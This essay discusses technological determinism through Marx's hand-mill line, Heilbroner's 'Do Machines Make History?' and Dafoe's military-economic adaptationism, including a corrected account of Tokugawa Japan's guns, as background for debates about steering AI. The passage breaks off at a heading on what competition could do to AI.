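# Marx's Hand-Mill Line and Heilbroner's Technological Determinism in Debates about Steering AI

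## What did Marx mean by the hand-mill and the steam-mill?

Technological determinism is a family of views about machines and history. Some stress that technology develops independently of what people want from it, some stress its power to shape society, and many stress both. In hard determinism, the extreme form, technology follows its own logic and fixes the social order, leaving people little or no choice. Chandler (1995) describes a version in which new technologies transform society at every level, from institutions to individuals. In soft determinism, technology strongly influences society, but social forces also shape technology. The main rival to determinism is social constructivism, which holds that social groups decide what technologies become through their interests and interpretations. In *Critical Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg credits constructivism with freeing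 the study of technology from determinism.

"Determinism" covers two questions that people often confuse. The sequence question is whether technologies arrive in a fixed order that nobody can much change. The social-order question is whether a given technology brings a particular kind of society with it. Someone can consistently answer yes to one and no to the other. They might think that the steam engine was bound to come, but that England could have run it under quite different owners.

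People who doubt that anyone can steer AI sometimes cite a line about mills that Karl Marx wrote in 1847. They reason that if a machine determines the kind of society that forms around it, laws and company policies can only adjust the details. The economist Robert Heilbroner used the same line to open a much-cited 1967 essay on whether machines make history.

A hand-mill grinds grain between two round stones, the upper one turned by hand. A steam-mill uses an engine instead. In *The Poverty of Philosophy*, Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". The two societies differ in how the people at the top get their income. *How Did the Feudal Economy Work?* (2025) contrasts a feudal economy, which rests on taking a surplus from peasants in produce, services or money, with a capitalist one, which rests on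 paying wages to workers.

### The passage against Proudhon

The book is a polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, and the mill line appears in the second of seven "observations" on his method. In the First Observation, Marx complains that economists treat the division of labour, credit and money as eternal categories. They explain how production works within these arrangements but not how the arrangements arose historically. Proudhon takes the categories ready-made and puts them in a logical order, saying that he is not concerned with their order in time. Marx mocks this method with the example of a house. If you take away its materials, then its form, then its dimensions, only pure quantity is left.

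In the Second Observation, Marx replies that economic categories are only theoretical expressions of the relations of production, the social relations in which people produce, such as those between lord and serf or employer and wage worker. According to Marx, Proudhon sees that people make cloth within definite relations but misses that these relations are "just as much produced by men as linen". This claim is odd to find three sentences before the hand-mill line, which is a slogan for determinism.

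Marx then says that social relations are "closely bound up" with productive forces, his term for the tools, materials, skill and labour power a society produces with. In the next sentence he gives this connection a direction. When men acquire new productive forces, they change their mode of production, which Marx glosses as their way of earning a living, and in doing so they change *all* their social relations. The line about the mills comes next. Marx then adds that "the same men" who fit their social relations to their productivity also produce ideas that fit those relations, so the economists' categories are "historical and transitory products".

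Marx uses the mills to support that last clause. The lord and the capitalist belong to particular periods, so the concepts that describe them do too. Marx is arguing with someone who puts ideas first, and he heavily emphasizes material causes. The line addresses the social-order question but not the sequence question, since he doesn't say how people come by new productive forces or whether steam had to follow muscle.

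Readers who argue that Marx was not a determinist point to his grammar, since "men" do the changing at every step until the mill becomes the subject. This is a fair point, but it isn't enough to support their reading, because people can change their relations and still have no real alternative. In the Fifth Observation Marx calls men "both the authors and the actors of their own drama", but he reaches that description by asking what their needs, productive forces and raw materials were in a given century. Elsewhere in the same book he says that a change in productive forces *necessarily* changes the relations of production.

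Marx returns to the hand-mill in the later section on the division of labour and machinery, where he writes that it "presupposes a different division of labour from the steam-mill". To presuppose something is to need it already in place, which sounds like the reverse of the earlier "gives". But the change of verb is weak evidence that Marx had changed his mind about which comes first, because he says in the previous sentence that labour is divided differently according to the instruments it has.

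In that section, Marx says machinery is "merely a productive force", no more an economic category than the ox that pulls the plough, while the workshop that uses it is a social relation. He says the workshop came before machinery, and he lists its preconditions as American gold and silver, the sea route to the East Indies, the colonies, lords who disbanded their retinues and left the men as vagrants, and peasants who lost their land as fields became pasture. He also lists progress in agriculture, the only item that is plainly a change in productive forces. In his account, machinery proper arrived only at the end of the 18th century, once the market had outgrown hand labour, and from 1825 almost every new invention resulted from a collision between workers and employers. He also gives an example from farming in which property determines whether people use machines at all. England uses them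 because its landholding is concentrated, while France, with its smallholdings, generally does not.

In the same few pages of 1847 in which Marx describes social relations giving rise to machines, he also describes machines changing social relations. The machine broke up the household in which one family both spun and wove, so that the spinner could live in England and the weaver in the East Indies.

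### Was Marx a determinist?

In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984) distinguishes two claims that a full technological determinist has to make. The first is that technical change is the most important cause of social change, and the second is that nothing, or at least nothing social, causes technical change. The first claim is close to a yes on the social-order question. The second is related to the sequence question but not quite the same, since technical change could have social causes and still follow a fairly fixed order.

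In *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* (1979), the philosopher William Shaw makes the best case for reading Marx as a determinist. He relies mainly on Marx's 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. Marx writes there that people enter relations of production "appropriate to a given stage" in the development of their productive forces. These forces grow until the existing relations hold them back, and then an era of social revolution begins. Shaw finds the same idea in a letter of December 1846, in the *Communist Manifesto* and in *Capital*, so the preface is hard to dismiss as a lapse.

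Marx only hints at why the productive forces should win, so Shaw reconstructs a mechanism. People do not like to give up productive gains. When the old relations of production can no longer manage the available forces, the economy runs into trouble, and the class that prevails is the one with both the interest and the capacity to run those forces well. The test case is Rome, which had workers without land or tools of their own, accumulated wealth and developed trade. On Marx's account, capitalism still failed to take root there because the productive forces were too low. In Shaw's reading, "determinism is not fatalism", because workers still make the revolution.

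Shaw's determinism is also less about machines than the label suggests. He counts skill, knowledge and experience among the productive forces, probably as the most important of them, and concedes that "technological determinism" is a slight misnomer. MacKenzie thinks the problem goes well beyond the name, because if the forces include conscious human labour, then people make history at least as much as machines do. He also notes that Shaw changes the meaning of a passage from the third volume of *Capital* by shortening it. Marx writes that the depth of certain contradictions *discloses* the moment when a crisis arrives, but Shaw's version reads "because of" the contradictions, which turns a symptom into a cause. The change is minor, and Shaw has many other passages to support his reading.

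MacKenzie's main evidence is the order of events in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), where capitalism starts with a change in ownership. A weaver who used to own a loom and sell the cloth becomes poor and goes to work for a merchant, who now owns the loom, the yarn and the product. The technique has not changed, and the weaver often works in the same cottage on the same kind of loom. Next, capitalists gather workers under one roof, which makes them easier to supervise. Then they split the work into small tasks. A wire might pass through seventy-two pairs of hands before it becomes a needle. Skilled workers can still resist, because the work depends on their skill. Marx brings in the machine only at this point, and it takes over both the skill and the tool. In this account, social relations shaped the technology. MacKenzie finds some support for it in Tine Bruland's later finding that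 industrial conflict steered invention in spinning, calico printing and wool combing, though he warns against taking inventors' own accounts at face value.

The machinery chapter of *Capital Volume One*, published twenty years after the mill line, contains a passage that is hard to reconcile with it. Marx writes that animals, water and wind began powering implements that a person merely drives, such as a mill turned by a crank, long before modern industry, "without creating any revolution in the mode of production". The steam engine, from its invention in the late 17th century down to 1780, "did not give rise to any industrial revolution" either. New working machines made a better engine necessary. In this account, mills changed their source of power while society stayed as it was. The same chapter gives determinists some support, since it says that in modern industry the revolution in the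 mode of production begins with the instruments of labour. But that claim covers only one period, which began when capitalists were already in charge.

Shaw's answer to the problem of order is that capitalists could come before factories, because the theory requires only that capitalist relations were a response to the productive forces of *their* day, and Marx says they were. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a more elegant answer in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He reads the 1859 preface as offering functional explanations, which explain a thing by what it does, as when a biologist says that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. On this reading, an economic structure exists because it gives the productive forces the most room for use and growth. Capitalist relations can then come before the forces they promote and still exist because of them. The philosopher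 Robert Nola takes this to show that Marx's model is functionalist and so not causally deterministic, though it still treats the productive forces as primary. Cohen's reading does need some process that selects the structures that work and discards the rest. Shaw's rational people and rising classes are one candidate, but whether such a process has really worked so well in history is an empirical question that quoting Marx can't settle.

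In *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990), the political scientist Bruce Bimber reserves the term "technological determinism" for views on which technology and the laws of nature settle what society comes next, whatever anyone wants. By that definition Marx is not a technological determinist, because he thinks history is driven by people's urge to develop their powers and, under capitalism, by the drive to accumulate, with machines as the means. Shaw would accept much of this as a description, since he too traces the growth of the productive forces to a human tendency to expand what we can do. He and Bimber therefore disagree partly about what "technological determinism" means.

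The remaining disagreement is about whether the forces of production shape the relations of production more than the relations shape them. Shaw seems right about Marx's general statements and MacKenzie about the detailed history, and Cohen's reading is probably the best available way of reconciling the two. None of the three reads Marx as a hard determinist about machines. Even Shaw says technology follows only a "rather loosely fixed sequence", with too many influences on its growth for it to have a science of its own.

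### The lord's mill

The line holds up poorly as medieval history. The French historian Marc Bloch wrote a classic essay on the water-mill. As Xaq Frohlich summarises it in *The Annales School*, the essay asks why the device spread only in the Middle Ages when Romans of the early Empire already had it. Part of Bloch's answer was that a society with plenty of slaves had little reason to save labour. He thought inventions become practical reality only "under the pressure of social forces". Recent research has revised some of the dates. *The Myth of Mills* (2025) points to large Roman installations such as the mill complex at Barbegal, and argues that there was more continuity between ancient and medieval milling than Bloch thought.

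Bloch's other finding does more damage. Lords who owned water-mills tried to suppress hand-mills, as MacKenzie notes in a footnote to the aphorism, because a central mill made it easier to collect dues. The miller kept a share of the grain for the lord. *Hand-Mills to Wind Turbines* gives one-thirteenth for serfs and one-twenty-fourth for free men in some places, and describes fines for peasants who ground at home. A man on his way to a rival mill could lose his horse to the lord and his flour to the lord's miller. The hand-mill was how a tenant got around the lord. If any mill belonged with feudal lordship it was the water-mill, and lordship did a good deal to decide which mill people used. (Chandler misquotes Marx's line with a "windmill" in place of the hand-mill, which is a slip in the text and arguably an improvement in the history, since lords claimed monopolies over windmills too.)

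The coercion had limits. The historian Richard Holt has argued that many English peasants chose to use the lord's mill because grinding by hand took so much time and work. In the late 13th century, the village of La Flamengrie, in the county of Hainaut in the Low Countries, won the right for every burgess to keep a hand-mill free of charge, and the lord's mill kept operating alongside them. So people had some reason to use the better machine even without coercion. This supports technological determinism a little, but it doesn't support the claim that the hand-mill gives you the lord.

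Shaw defends the line by giving up its literal claim. He writes that feudal society comes from "the general level of technology and labor skill" that the hand-mill stands for, not from the hand-mill itself. Hand-mills and water-mills then belong to the same broad level, so it matters little which one a village used. This is a reasonable reading of an aphorism, and it answers Bloch's evidence, but it makes the thesis much weaker. The Romans also ground grain by hand and by water, and they had a society of masters and slaves. A level of technology broad enough to cover both Rome and medieval France might explain why neither was capitalist, but it can't explain why one had slaves and the other serfs. Shaw admits that the theory is not testable "in any straightforward fashion", partly because it doesn't fix how long social relations have to adjust. The thesis is now only that a given level of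 productive power rules some societies out, as feudal manors could not have run a world of factories, and it doesn't explain which of the remaining ones people end up with.

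## What did Heilbroner argue, and how hard was his determinism?

Robert Heilbroner taught economics at the New School for Social Research in New York and wrote *The Worldly Philosophers*, a popular history of economic thought. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), he put Marx's line about the mills under his title and asked how much of it he could defend. He starts by saying that machines obviously make some of history and, just as clearly, do not make all of it. To keep the subject manageable, he considers only their effect on the socioeconomic order, leaving out the technology of war, the effect of radio and television on political attitudes, and the way machines change the texture of daily life. He asks whether medieval technology brought about feudalism, whether industrial technology is necessary and sufficient for capitalism, and whether the computer and the atom will produce a new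 order. Leaving out war is a large omission, since competition between states is one of the likelier reasons for a society to adopt machines it might not otherwise want.

He then draws two questions from Marx's line about mills giving us lords and capitalists. The first, the sequence question, is why the mills come in the order they do. The second, the social-order question, is what Marx means by "gives", or how a way of producing things acts on social relations. His answers to the two questions differ a lot in strength.

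### One grand avenue

Heilbroner believes technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so the steam-mill comes after the hand-mill because it is the next stage. In his view, a society cannot reach the hydroelectric plant before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before it has lived with electricity. He applies this order only to societies that want to develop a technology of production. He grants that many have not wanted to, and he leaves open whether a given society ever will.

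He offers three pieces of evidence, starting with simultaneous invention. People working separately often invent the same thing at about the same time, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did when both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Heilbroner cites a 1961 paper on the subject by the sociologist Robert Merton and infers that inventors work along a well-defined frontier of knowledge rather than picking ideas at random.

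This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, since the world would have had telephones fairly soon without Bell. But Bell and Gray lived in the same country and both came to the problem from work on the telegraph, so the coincidence may owe as much to shared demand as to any order in nature. A better test of a fixed sequence would be whether societies with no contact took the same steps in the same order. Heilbroner comes close to this test only in a footnote, where he suggests that science developed in roughly parallel stages in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the West since the Renaissance. He calls the question "very uncertain", and the cases are not independent, because Arab scholars read the Greeks and Europeans read both.

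Heilbroner also points out that inventions cluster, citing the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Gilfillan asked how inventions with no common cause could arrive in such groups. That's a fair question, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that technology advances along a single avenue. If there are 21 ways to fly, the state of knowledge may determine roughly when people start to fly but not what they fly in.

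Simultaneous invention is also a poor match for Heilbroner's claim, because it concerns the first appearance of a device, while his claim concerns whole ages in which a society runs on steam or on electricity. Technosphere Magazine's *Creole Technologies* calls the habit of conflating invention with technology "deep-seated", even among scholars who stress the social side. Heilbroner himself gives an example of an invention that was not widely adopted where it first appeared. The system of interchangeable parts was developed in France and then independently in England, but it did not take hold in either country. He thinks it succeeded in America mainly because the government supported it and because it appealed to a country with high labour costs and no guild traditions.

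Heilbroner's argument from the absence of leaps is that technology, like nature, moves in small steps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He says most advances look incremental, "particularly in retrospect", but hindsight probably explains much of that appearance, since a history that starts from the machines that succeeded tends to leave out the lines of development that went nowhere. Small steps also don't imply a single path, because a series of them can lead in many directions.

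Predictability is the weakest of the three. Heilbroner gives no record of successful forecasts, only his guess that many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology could do in twenty-five or even fifty years. Their willingness to predict wouldn't show that they were right, and one of his own footnotes points to a catalogue of "chastening mistakes". Even a good record would be ambiguous evidence, because governments and firms put money into what they expect to be possible, which helps the forecasts come true.

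### Hero's toy and Watt's cylinders

Heilbroner concedes that none of this is proof, so he looks for reasons why technology should develop in a particular order. He finds two constraints, what a society knows and what it can make. The steam engine illustrates both. Hero of Alexandria described a working steam device, the aeolipile, in antiquity. Resilience's *The Dialectic of Tech and Society* (2022) cites the historian Lewis Mumford's observation that early steam devices opened heavy temple doors, centuries before anyone found more practical uses for them. Some people therefore knew that steam could move things, but that knowledge did not lead to an age of steam.

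Besides that knowledge, building an engine that produces power economically requires casting large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great difficulty getting a piston to fit its cylinder. Heilbroner concludes that an industrial technology was impossible until metalworking was established and a machine-tool industry had at least begun. He gives Charles Babbage's calculating machine as an example of a machine "born too soon".

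The constraint also applies well beyond the workshop that builds the engine. When one key product changes, many other industries must change theirs to fit, which Heilbroner calls technological congruence. They can do this only if they are already specialised. Specialisation depends considerably on how much capital a society has, and capital builds up slowly. Heilbroner therefore treats the accumulation of capital as an independent regulator of what a society can make.

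This is the best part of his case for a sequence, but it makes the sequence less purely technological, because societies accumulate capital under particular arrangements of property and labour. Marx suggests this when he lists colonies, silver and dispossessed peasants. By MacKenzie's standard, his argument already falls short of full determinism.

The constraints also don't establish that technology must follow a single path, because they only rule out some technologies coming early. A university may require algebra before calculus and still let students take statistics before either. Some of Heilbroner's examples are real prerequisites. A nuclear power station makes electricity, so it is of little use to a society without wires and motors. The hydroelectric plant is a more doubtful example. Water drives its turbine, and it seems to depend on steam mostly through the metalworking and machine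 tools that developed alongside the steam engine. Those might have developed by another route, though we can't rerun history to check.

Heilbroner sees this problem. He warns that arguments about technical sequences are "easily faulted as post hoc ergo propter hoc", the mistake of supposing that one thing caused another because it came first. He finally asks the reader to accept that a "roughly ordered progression" of productive technology is plausible enough to deserve empirical research. "Roughly ordered" is a much weaker claim than "one and only one", though he still thinks the technology's development is predictable in principle.

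### The industrial manager

On the question of social order, Heilbroner again narrows the subject. He sets culture aside and considers only the relations that belong directly to production. Within those limits, he says, a technology imposes a definite pattern on society in two ways.

Heilbroner argues that a technology needs a particular kind of workforce. He takes the hand-mill to stand for late medieval technology in general, which needed skilled or semi-skilled craftsmen who could work at home or in a small workshop, at times that varied with the season. The steam-mill stands for 19th-century technology, which needed less-skilled operatives who worked in a factory during the hours the machinery ran. Electronics raised the share of skilled attendants again, and he expected automation to change the mix further and perhaps to cut drastically the amount of labour required.

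Heilbroner also argues that a technology requires a particular hierarchy. An 18th-century workshop, where a master worked beside his employee, was organized differently from a 19th-century factory, where a manager oversaw the workers, and a semi-automated plant with continuous flow is organized differently from both. More intricate processes require more elaborate controls to keep them running.

Heilbroner probably overstates steam's role in creating the factory, since in *Capital* the supervised workshop comes before the machine. But a steam-driven cotton mill could hardly have run with spinners who came and went as they pleased.

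None of this determines who owns the mill. Heilbroner points out that the Soviet Union called itself socialist, though its technical base was much like that of old-fashioned capitalism. He says Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the "industrial manager". This correction keeps Marx's claim about how people work but drops his claim about property, which for Marx was the point. Events in the 1990s support Heilbroner here, since private owners took over much of Soviet industry with its old machinery still in place.

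Older examples also count heavily against Marx's aphorism taken literally. Assimakopoulos (2022), in *Technological Determinism*, reports Max Weber's comment that the hand-mill was used in many social settings, and adds that railways did not destroy the Indian caste system. The Resilience essay cites the social theorist Murray Bookchin, who held that the increasingly egalitarian Iroquois and the rigidly hierarchical Inca relied on very similar tools. These cases weaken Heilbroner's position much less, because he no longer tried to derive a society's politics from its tools.

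Heilbroner is cautious even about the workplace. Gilfillan had mocked engineers for saying that the typewriter brought women into offices, when women in Japan worked in offices with almost no help from typewriters. Engineers also design machines to suit the available workers, including their education and cost, so a machine reflects the social relations of work as well as shaping them.

Heilbroner's argument leads him to predict what jobs the society of the computer will have, but not who will be in charge. He writes that we cannot say whether it will give us "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but that it will surely give us the technician and the bureaucrat.

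### Soft determinism and its period

Heilbroner calls his position "soft determinism". He takes the phrase from the philosopher William James, who used it with some scorn for people who think that everything is determined and still want to talk about freedom. Heilbroner applies it, without the scorn, to the influence of machines on social relations.

Heilbroner then turns to what he has "swept under" the rug and raises three objections to determinism himself. The first is that inventing is a social activity, which some societies pursue and others do not. Classical China developed great technical expertise in some fields but neglected production, and Heilbroner admits that we know extremely little about why. The second is that rewards and incentives steer invention towards war, the arts, farming or industry. He uses interchangeable parts as an example. The third is that a new technique has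 to suit existing institutions. Labour-saving machinery finds few buyers where labour is cheap, and slavery seems generally to have held back machine technology.

After these concessions, Heilbroner no longer treats technology as the prime mover of history. He calls it a "mediating factor", meaning that technology and society act on each other. He also limits the thesis to Western society since 1700, where he thinks technology was clearly a major force. Even for that period, he says that the rising inventor-manufacturer gave us the steam-mill as well as the other way round, reversing Marx's line before he reinstates it.

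In his account, three things set that period apart. Capitalism was the first system to direct inventive ability systematically towards production. The market then determined which techniques spread, so technical change affected people as an impersonal force, and the prevailing belief in laissez-faire discouraged governments from softening its effects. From the middle of the 19th century, organised science also drove technical change. Under these conditions, technology looks autonomous. Heilbroner concludes that technological determinism is the problem of a particular epoch, one of "high capitalism and low socialism", in which technical change is unrestrained and the agencies that might control it are still rudimentary. He expects the problem to last until the public has far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

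So Heilbroner was not a hard determinist. He comes close to giving technology its own logic when he writes of the grand avenue, but he denies that technology fixes the social order when he leaves open the choice between capitalist and commissar. L. M. Sacasas, reviewing the 1994 volume that reprinted the essay, treats the essay as representative of what Bimber calls nomological determinism, the strict, law-like kind. That description fits the opening pages much better than the essay as a whole. The passages on the market sound more deterministic, but in them Heilbroner attributes technology's apparent autonomy to how societies have arranged their affairs, and societies can change those arrangements.

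It is less clear how much public control would change. Heilbroner says that a socialism bent on maximising output or minimising costs would face the same pressure, so a change of owner would not be enough. If the sequence is as fixed as he first suggests, public control could alter how fast technology develops and how people use it, but not the order of the stages. He never says in the essay what the new controls would be.

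### The 1994 reconsideration

The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx reprinted the essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), for which Heilbroner wrote a new chapter, "Technological Determinism Revisited". In 1967 he had described the workforce and hierarchy that a machine requires, but had said much less about why people would supply them. The new chapter explains this through economic behaviour. Machines change what things cost and what work pays, and people who want to earn more or spend less respond in fairly regular ways. Assimakopoulos describes this as a heuristic notion of determinism, which is meant for studying how machines make history in a specific context and does not imply that they act autonomously.

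This improves the theory by giving it a mechanism that one can look for, but it also limits where the theory applies. Price signals have little effect where custom and force govern work, as when the lord fined his tenants for grinding at home instead of leaving them to compare costs. In a market society, the mechanism suggests a way to intervene, since taxes, subsidies and liability rules all change what is profitable.

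By then most historians of technology had moved away from determinism. The National Academies' *Engineering as a Social Enterprise* (1991) describes this shift as taking place over the previous quarter of a century, so it would have begun at about the time of Heilbroner's first essay. Thomas Hughes's history of electric power is the most damaging reply to Heilbroner's grand avenue, because electricity is one of Heilbroner's own stages. *Technological inevitability* (2008) recounts that alternating and direct current competed as the basis for power transmission, and that municipalities in England, France and the United States ended up with substantially different power stations and networks because their political requirements differed. Hughes concluded that there is "no one best way" to build a dynamo.

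Heilbroner has a partial answer, since he had asked readers to look at "broad outlines" rather than inner detail, at least for the growth of science, and all three countries did electrify after industrialising with steam. Thomas Misa, another contributor to the volume, argues that this sort of disagreement comes from the different scales at which people work. In Sacasas's summary, claims that look sound across centuries fail when a historian examines a single firm, where the large trends are invisible. Misa recommends studying institutions between these two scales. His later paper *Findings follow framings navigating the empirical turn* proposes inquiries at several scales at once.

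Misa is probably right about why the two sides talk past each other, but his explanation doesn't justify "one and only one". If the avenue is wide enough for three different electricity systems, people still have a good deal to decide. Hughes adds a point about timing that Heilbroner's essay lacks. He thinks social forces best explain a technical system while it is young, but that a mature system gathers "momentum" and does more to shape society. On that view, a city had real choices about its electricity supply at the start, and far fewer once it had paid for the generators and laid the cables.

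## How does Dafoe explain technology's pull, and what room does he leave for choice?

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains why societies adopt the technologies they do. Half of his explanation is war, which Heilbroner left out of his 1967 essay. Dafoe opens the paper by asking who, if anyone, controls technological change. He answers, roughly, that people do, but that competition with other people limits which choices can last.

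He also checked how scholars use the term. He took the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals in the study of technology. Of these 60 references, 25 contained an explicit judgement of determinism, and 76 percent of the 25 were critical. The sample is small and comes from a field that had largely turned to constructivism, so it is evidence of the term's reputation but very little evidence of whether determinists are wrong. The result fits Dafoe's own experience, as he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a February 2025 podcast interview that his PhD department at Cornell had dismissed determinism as a straw man that nobody serious defended.

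Dafoe places constructivism and determinism at opposite ends of a continuum. He rejects both extremes and uses "technological determinism" for views that lean towards the determinist end. Some of these views are quite mild. One is that people can use technology to control other people, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach a riot. Another is Hughes's idea of momentum. A city that has spread out around the car, for example, is hard to turn back into one for pedestrians.

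Dafoe holds a mild version of Heilbroner's claim that inventions follow a cumulative order, and the paper cites Heilbroner for it. He finds it hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal power, and he calls the general point "almost a truism". Although people cite Marx, Heilbroner and Dafoe as determinists, Dafoe is not defending Marx's line about the hand-mill. The paper does not appear to cite Marx, and Dafoe doesn't discuss the line in the 2025 interview or in his 2022 chapter on governing AI.

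### Ripples and tides

Dafoe wanted to explain some very regular long-run patterns. The number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially for decades, so steadily that people could predict it years ahead. Farming spread across the world even though it probably made the typical person less healthy for a long time, which would be puzzling if history were just the sum of what people try to achieve.

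Constructivists mostly study how engineers, firms and users made particular decisions, and they find rival designs, dead ends and people who did not know how things would turn out. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says that the closer scholars get to daily life, the more likely they are to conclude that individuals and ideas matter most, while those who study centuries are more likely to reach determinist conclusions. Misa made much the same point in 1994.

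To show how both groups can be right, Dafoe imagines scientists who study waves. Some find that wind makes ripples, and others that thrown rocks make waves. Another notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but cannot say how the Moon could pull on water. The others would be wrong to dismiss this pattern just because nothing they study explains it, since the Moon does explain the tide, just as wind explains the ripples.

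Dafoe also explains why determinism should be hard to see up close. Over several centuries, war is common almost everywhere, but a close study of one town over one decade may not find any. Someone who reads a ministry's minutes will find officials arguing about budgets and designs, but fear of a stronger neighbour may already have limited their options.

The analogy slightly favors determinists, because we already know the Moon theorist was right. Many long-run patterns are coincidences, or have several causes that happen to have similar effects. Dafoe accepts that a pattern without a mechanism is a challenge for anyone who believes in it, and his paper offers a mechanism.

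### How competition does the pushing

The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". He calls this theory military-economic adaptationism.

Suppose a new technology would give an advantage in wealth or arms to any group that used it well. Suppose also that at least one group does use it, and competes with its neighbours strongly enough for the advantage to matter. The neighbours can ignore the technology for a while, but eventually they either adopt it or lose resources to the group that did. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and without the technology having a will of its own.

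If those three conditions hold, a way of life that weakens a society against its rivals will not last, however much its members like it. Rival societies will also come to resemble each other in whatever helps them win. But the theory leaves room for choice in things that hardly affect who wins, and societies can go on differing in those. It also leaves room for choice when one of the conditions fails, for instance because nobody has adopted the technology yet or because the rivals are too far away.

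In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe describes these pressures as layers. Two people who want to build something can build it. To spread it everywhere, they need money and they need other groups not to stop them. A civilisation has to survive economic and military rivals. In his thesis, he put the natural environment in a layer above that competition, since a society can beat its rivals and still ruin the land it lives on.

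Dafoe's theory also addresses how technology shapes the social order, because competition acts on machines and institutions together. On his theory, competition favours whatever arrangement of owners, workers and officials gets the most wealth or power out of the steam engine. There may be more than one such arrangement, so the engine does not by itself produce the industrial capitalist. Defeat and bankruptcy could also plausibly be the selection process missing from Cohen's reading of Marx, though they select for success against rivals, which need not mean growth in the productive forces.

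Most societies change without having to be conquered first. Dafoe calls this advance adaptation "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel so that they can reject bad designs without crashing aeroplanes. A government does something similar when it studies a neighbour's army and reforms its own before any war. This explains how war could shape societies that rarely fight.

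It also makes the theory harder to test. A minister who builds railways because he fears invasion could leave records very similar to those of one who builds them because he thinks that great nations have railways. Dafoe grants that someone could attribute the same behaviour to the ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. He therefore looked for a society that had gone against what competition rewarded and then changed course under pressure that visibly came from outside.

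### Japan's guns

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. In the account he gave 80,000 Hours, Japan had firearms at the start of this period and "sort of uninvented" them. The shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Samurai stayed at the top of society, and Japan wanted little to do with foreigners for roughly 200 years.

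US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to open Japan to trade. His steamships could move against the wind without sails, and he demonstrated his cannon. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. After some 15 years of upheaval, the Meiji Restoration returned the emperor to the head of the state. The new government sent people to the West to learn its industrial arts, and within several decades Japan was a great power. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese did have a choice, but only as long as the West chose not to force a different one on them.

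Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Dafoe, pointed out that the sea had allowed Japan to fall so far behind. A kingdom on the Asian steppes could not have done so, because it would have had to worry constantly about invasion. This supports Dafoe's theory because it ties the length of the delay to how hard Japan was to attack.

But the part of the story about guns is largely wrong. A 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, popularized it by claiming that Japan had become almost entirely gun-free. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, explains why historians of Japan reject this. People of every class kept firearms, and villagers often had more of them than warriors did. In 1687 the villagers of the Matsumoto domain held over 1,000 guns and its warriors only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586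 by 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639. Other historians writing in English have also refuted Perrin, including David Howell in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009).

According to Enomoto, the controls mostly concerned private violence and who could carry swords, since swords marked a person's class. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out whole villages if they used guns, bows or spears to fight over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. After a single government ended more than a century of war between domains, people had less need to carry weapons for self-defence.

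Dafoe therefore loses the most striking part of his example, a society that deliberately forgot how to make a useful weapon, but most of his argument still holds. The steamship and its cannon frightened the Japanese in 1853, and hunting guns in mountain villages were no defense against them. The corrected history even fits the theory in one respect, since it suggests that when war stopped, people used guns as farm tools and governed them by local custom. But the example no longer shows that a country can renounce a military technology while it still has a military use for it, so anyone who hopes that governments will do this with AI should be careful about citing Tokugawa Japan.

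The Meiji reforms also show that competition can leave much open to choice. Japan was under heavy pressure to get modern ships and factories, but it is much less clear that this pressure required an emperor. Rival Japanese groups fought over what the new order should be.

Dafoe takes a second case from Hughes's history of electric power, which posed a problem for Heilbroner. Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its attachment to local government, until the First World War made their extra cost unaffordable and pushed the country towards a national grid.

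### Where the pressure is weaker

Dafoe thinks the strength of competition varies. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world now has much more of a shared culture. Britain, for example, does not set its housing policy out of fear that France will invade. Still, he thinks a warning about falling behind an adversary can influence domestic politics in almost any country.

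Economic competition differs from war because governments can set its rules. A factory owner who shortens the working day alone may lose business to a rival who doesn't, but a law that binds both removes the disadvantage. The market still rewards efficiency, but within limits that people chose. Such laws are one form of the public control that Heilbroner found lacking in 1967. Such control works much less well between great powers, because they have no higher authority to make the law.

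Dafoe also warns against explanations that fit any outcome. If a technology spreads, an adaptationist can say that it must have been useful, and if it doesn't, that competition must have been too weak. Avoiding this requires measuring the competition separately, before looking at what happened. Japan's geography provides some independent evidence of how strong the competition was, but a theory that allows a delay of 200 years is still hard to refute. Such a delay also matters to the people living through it, and someone who wants to steer AI would welcome a choice that lasted even 100 years.

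### What competition could do to AI

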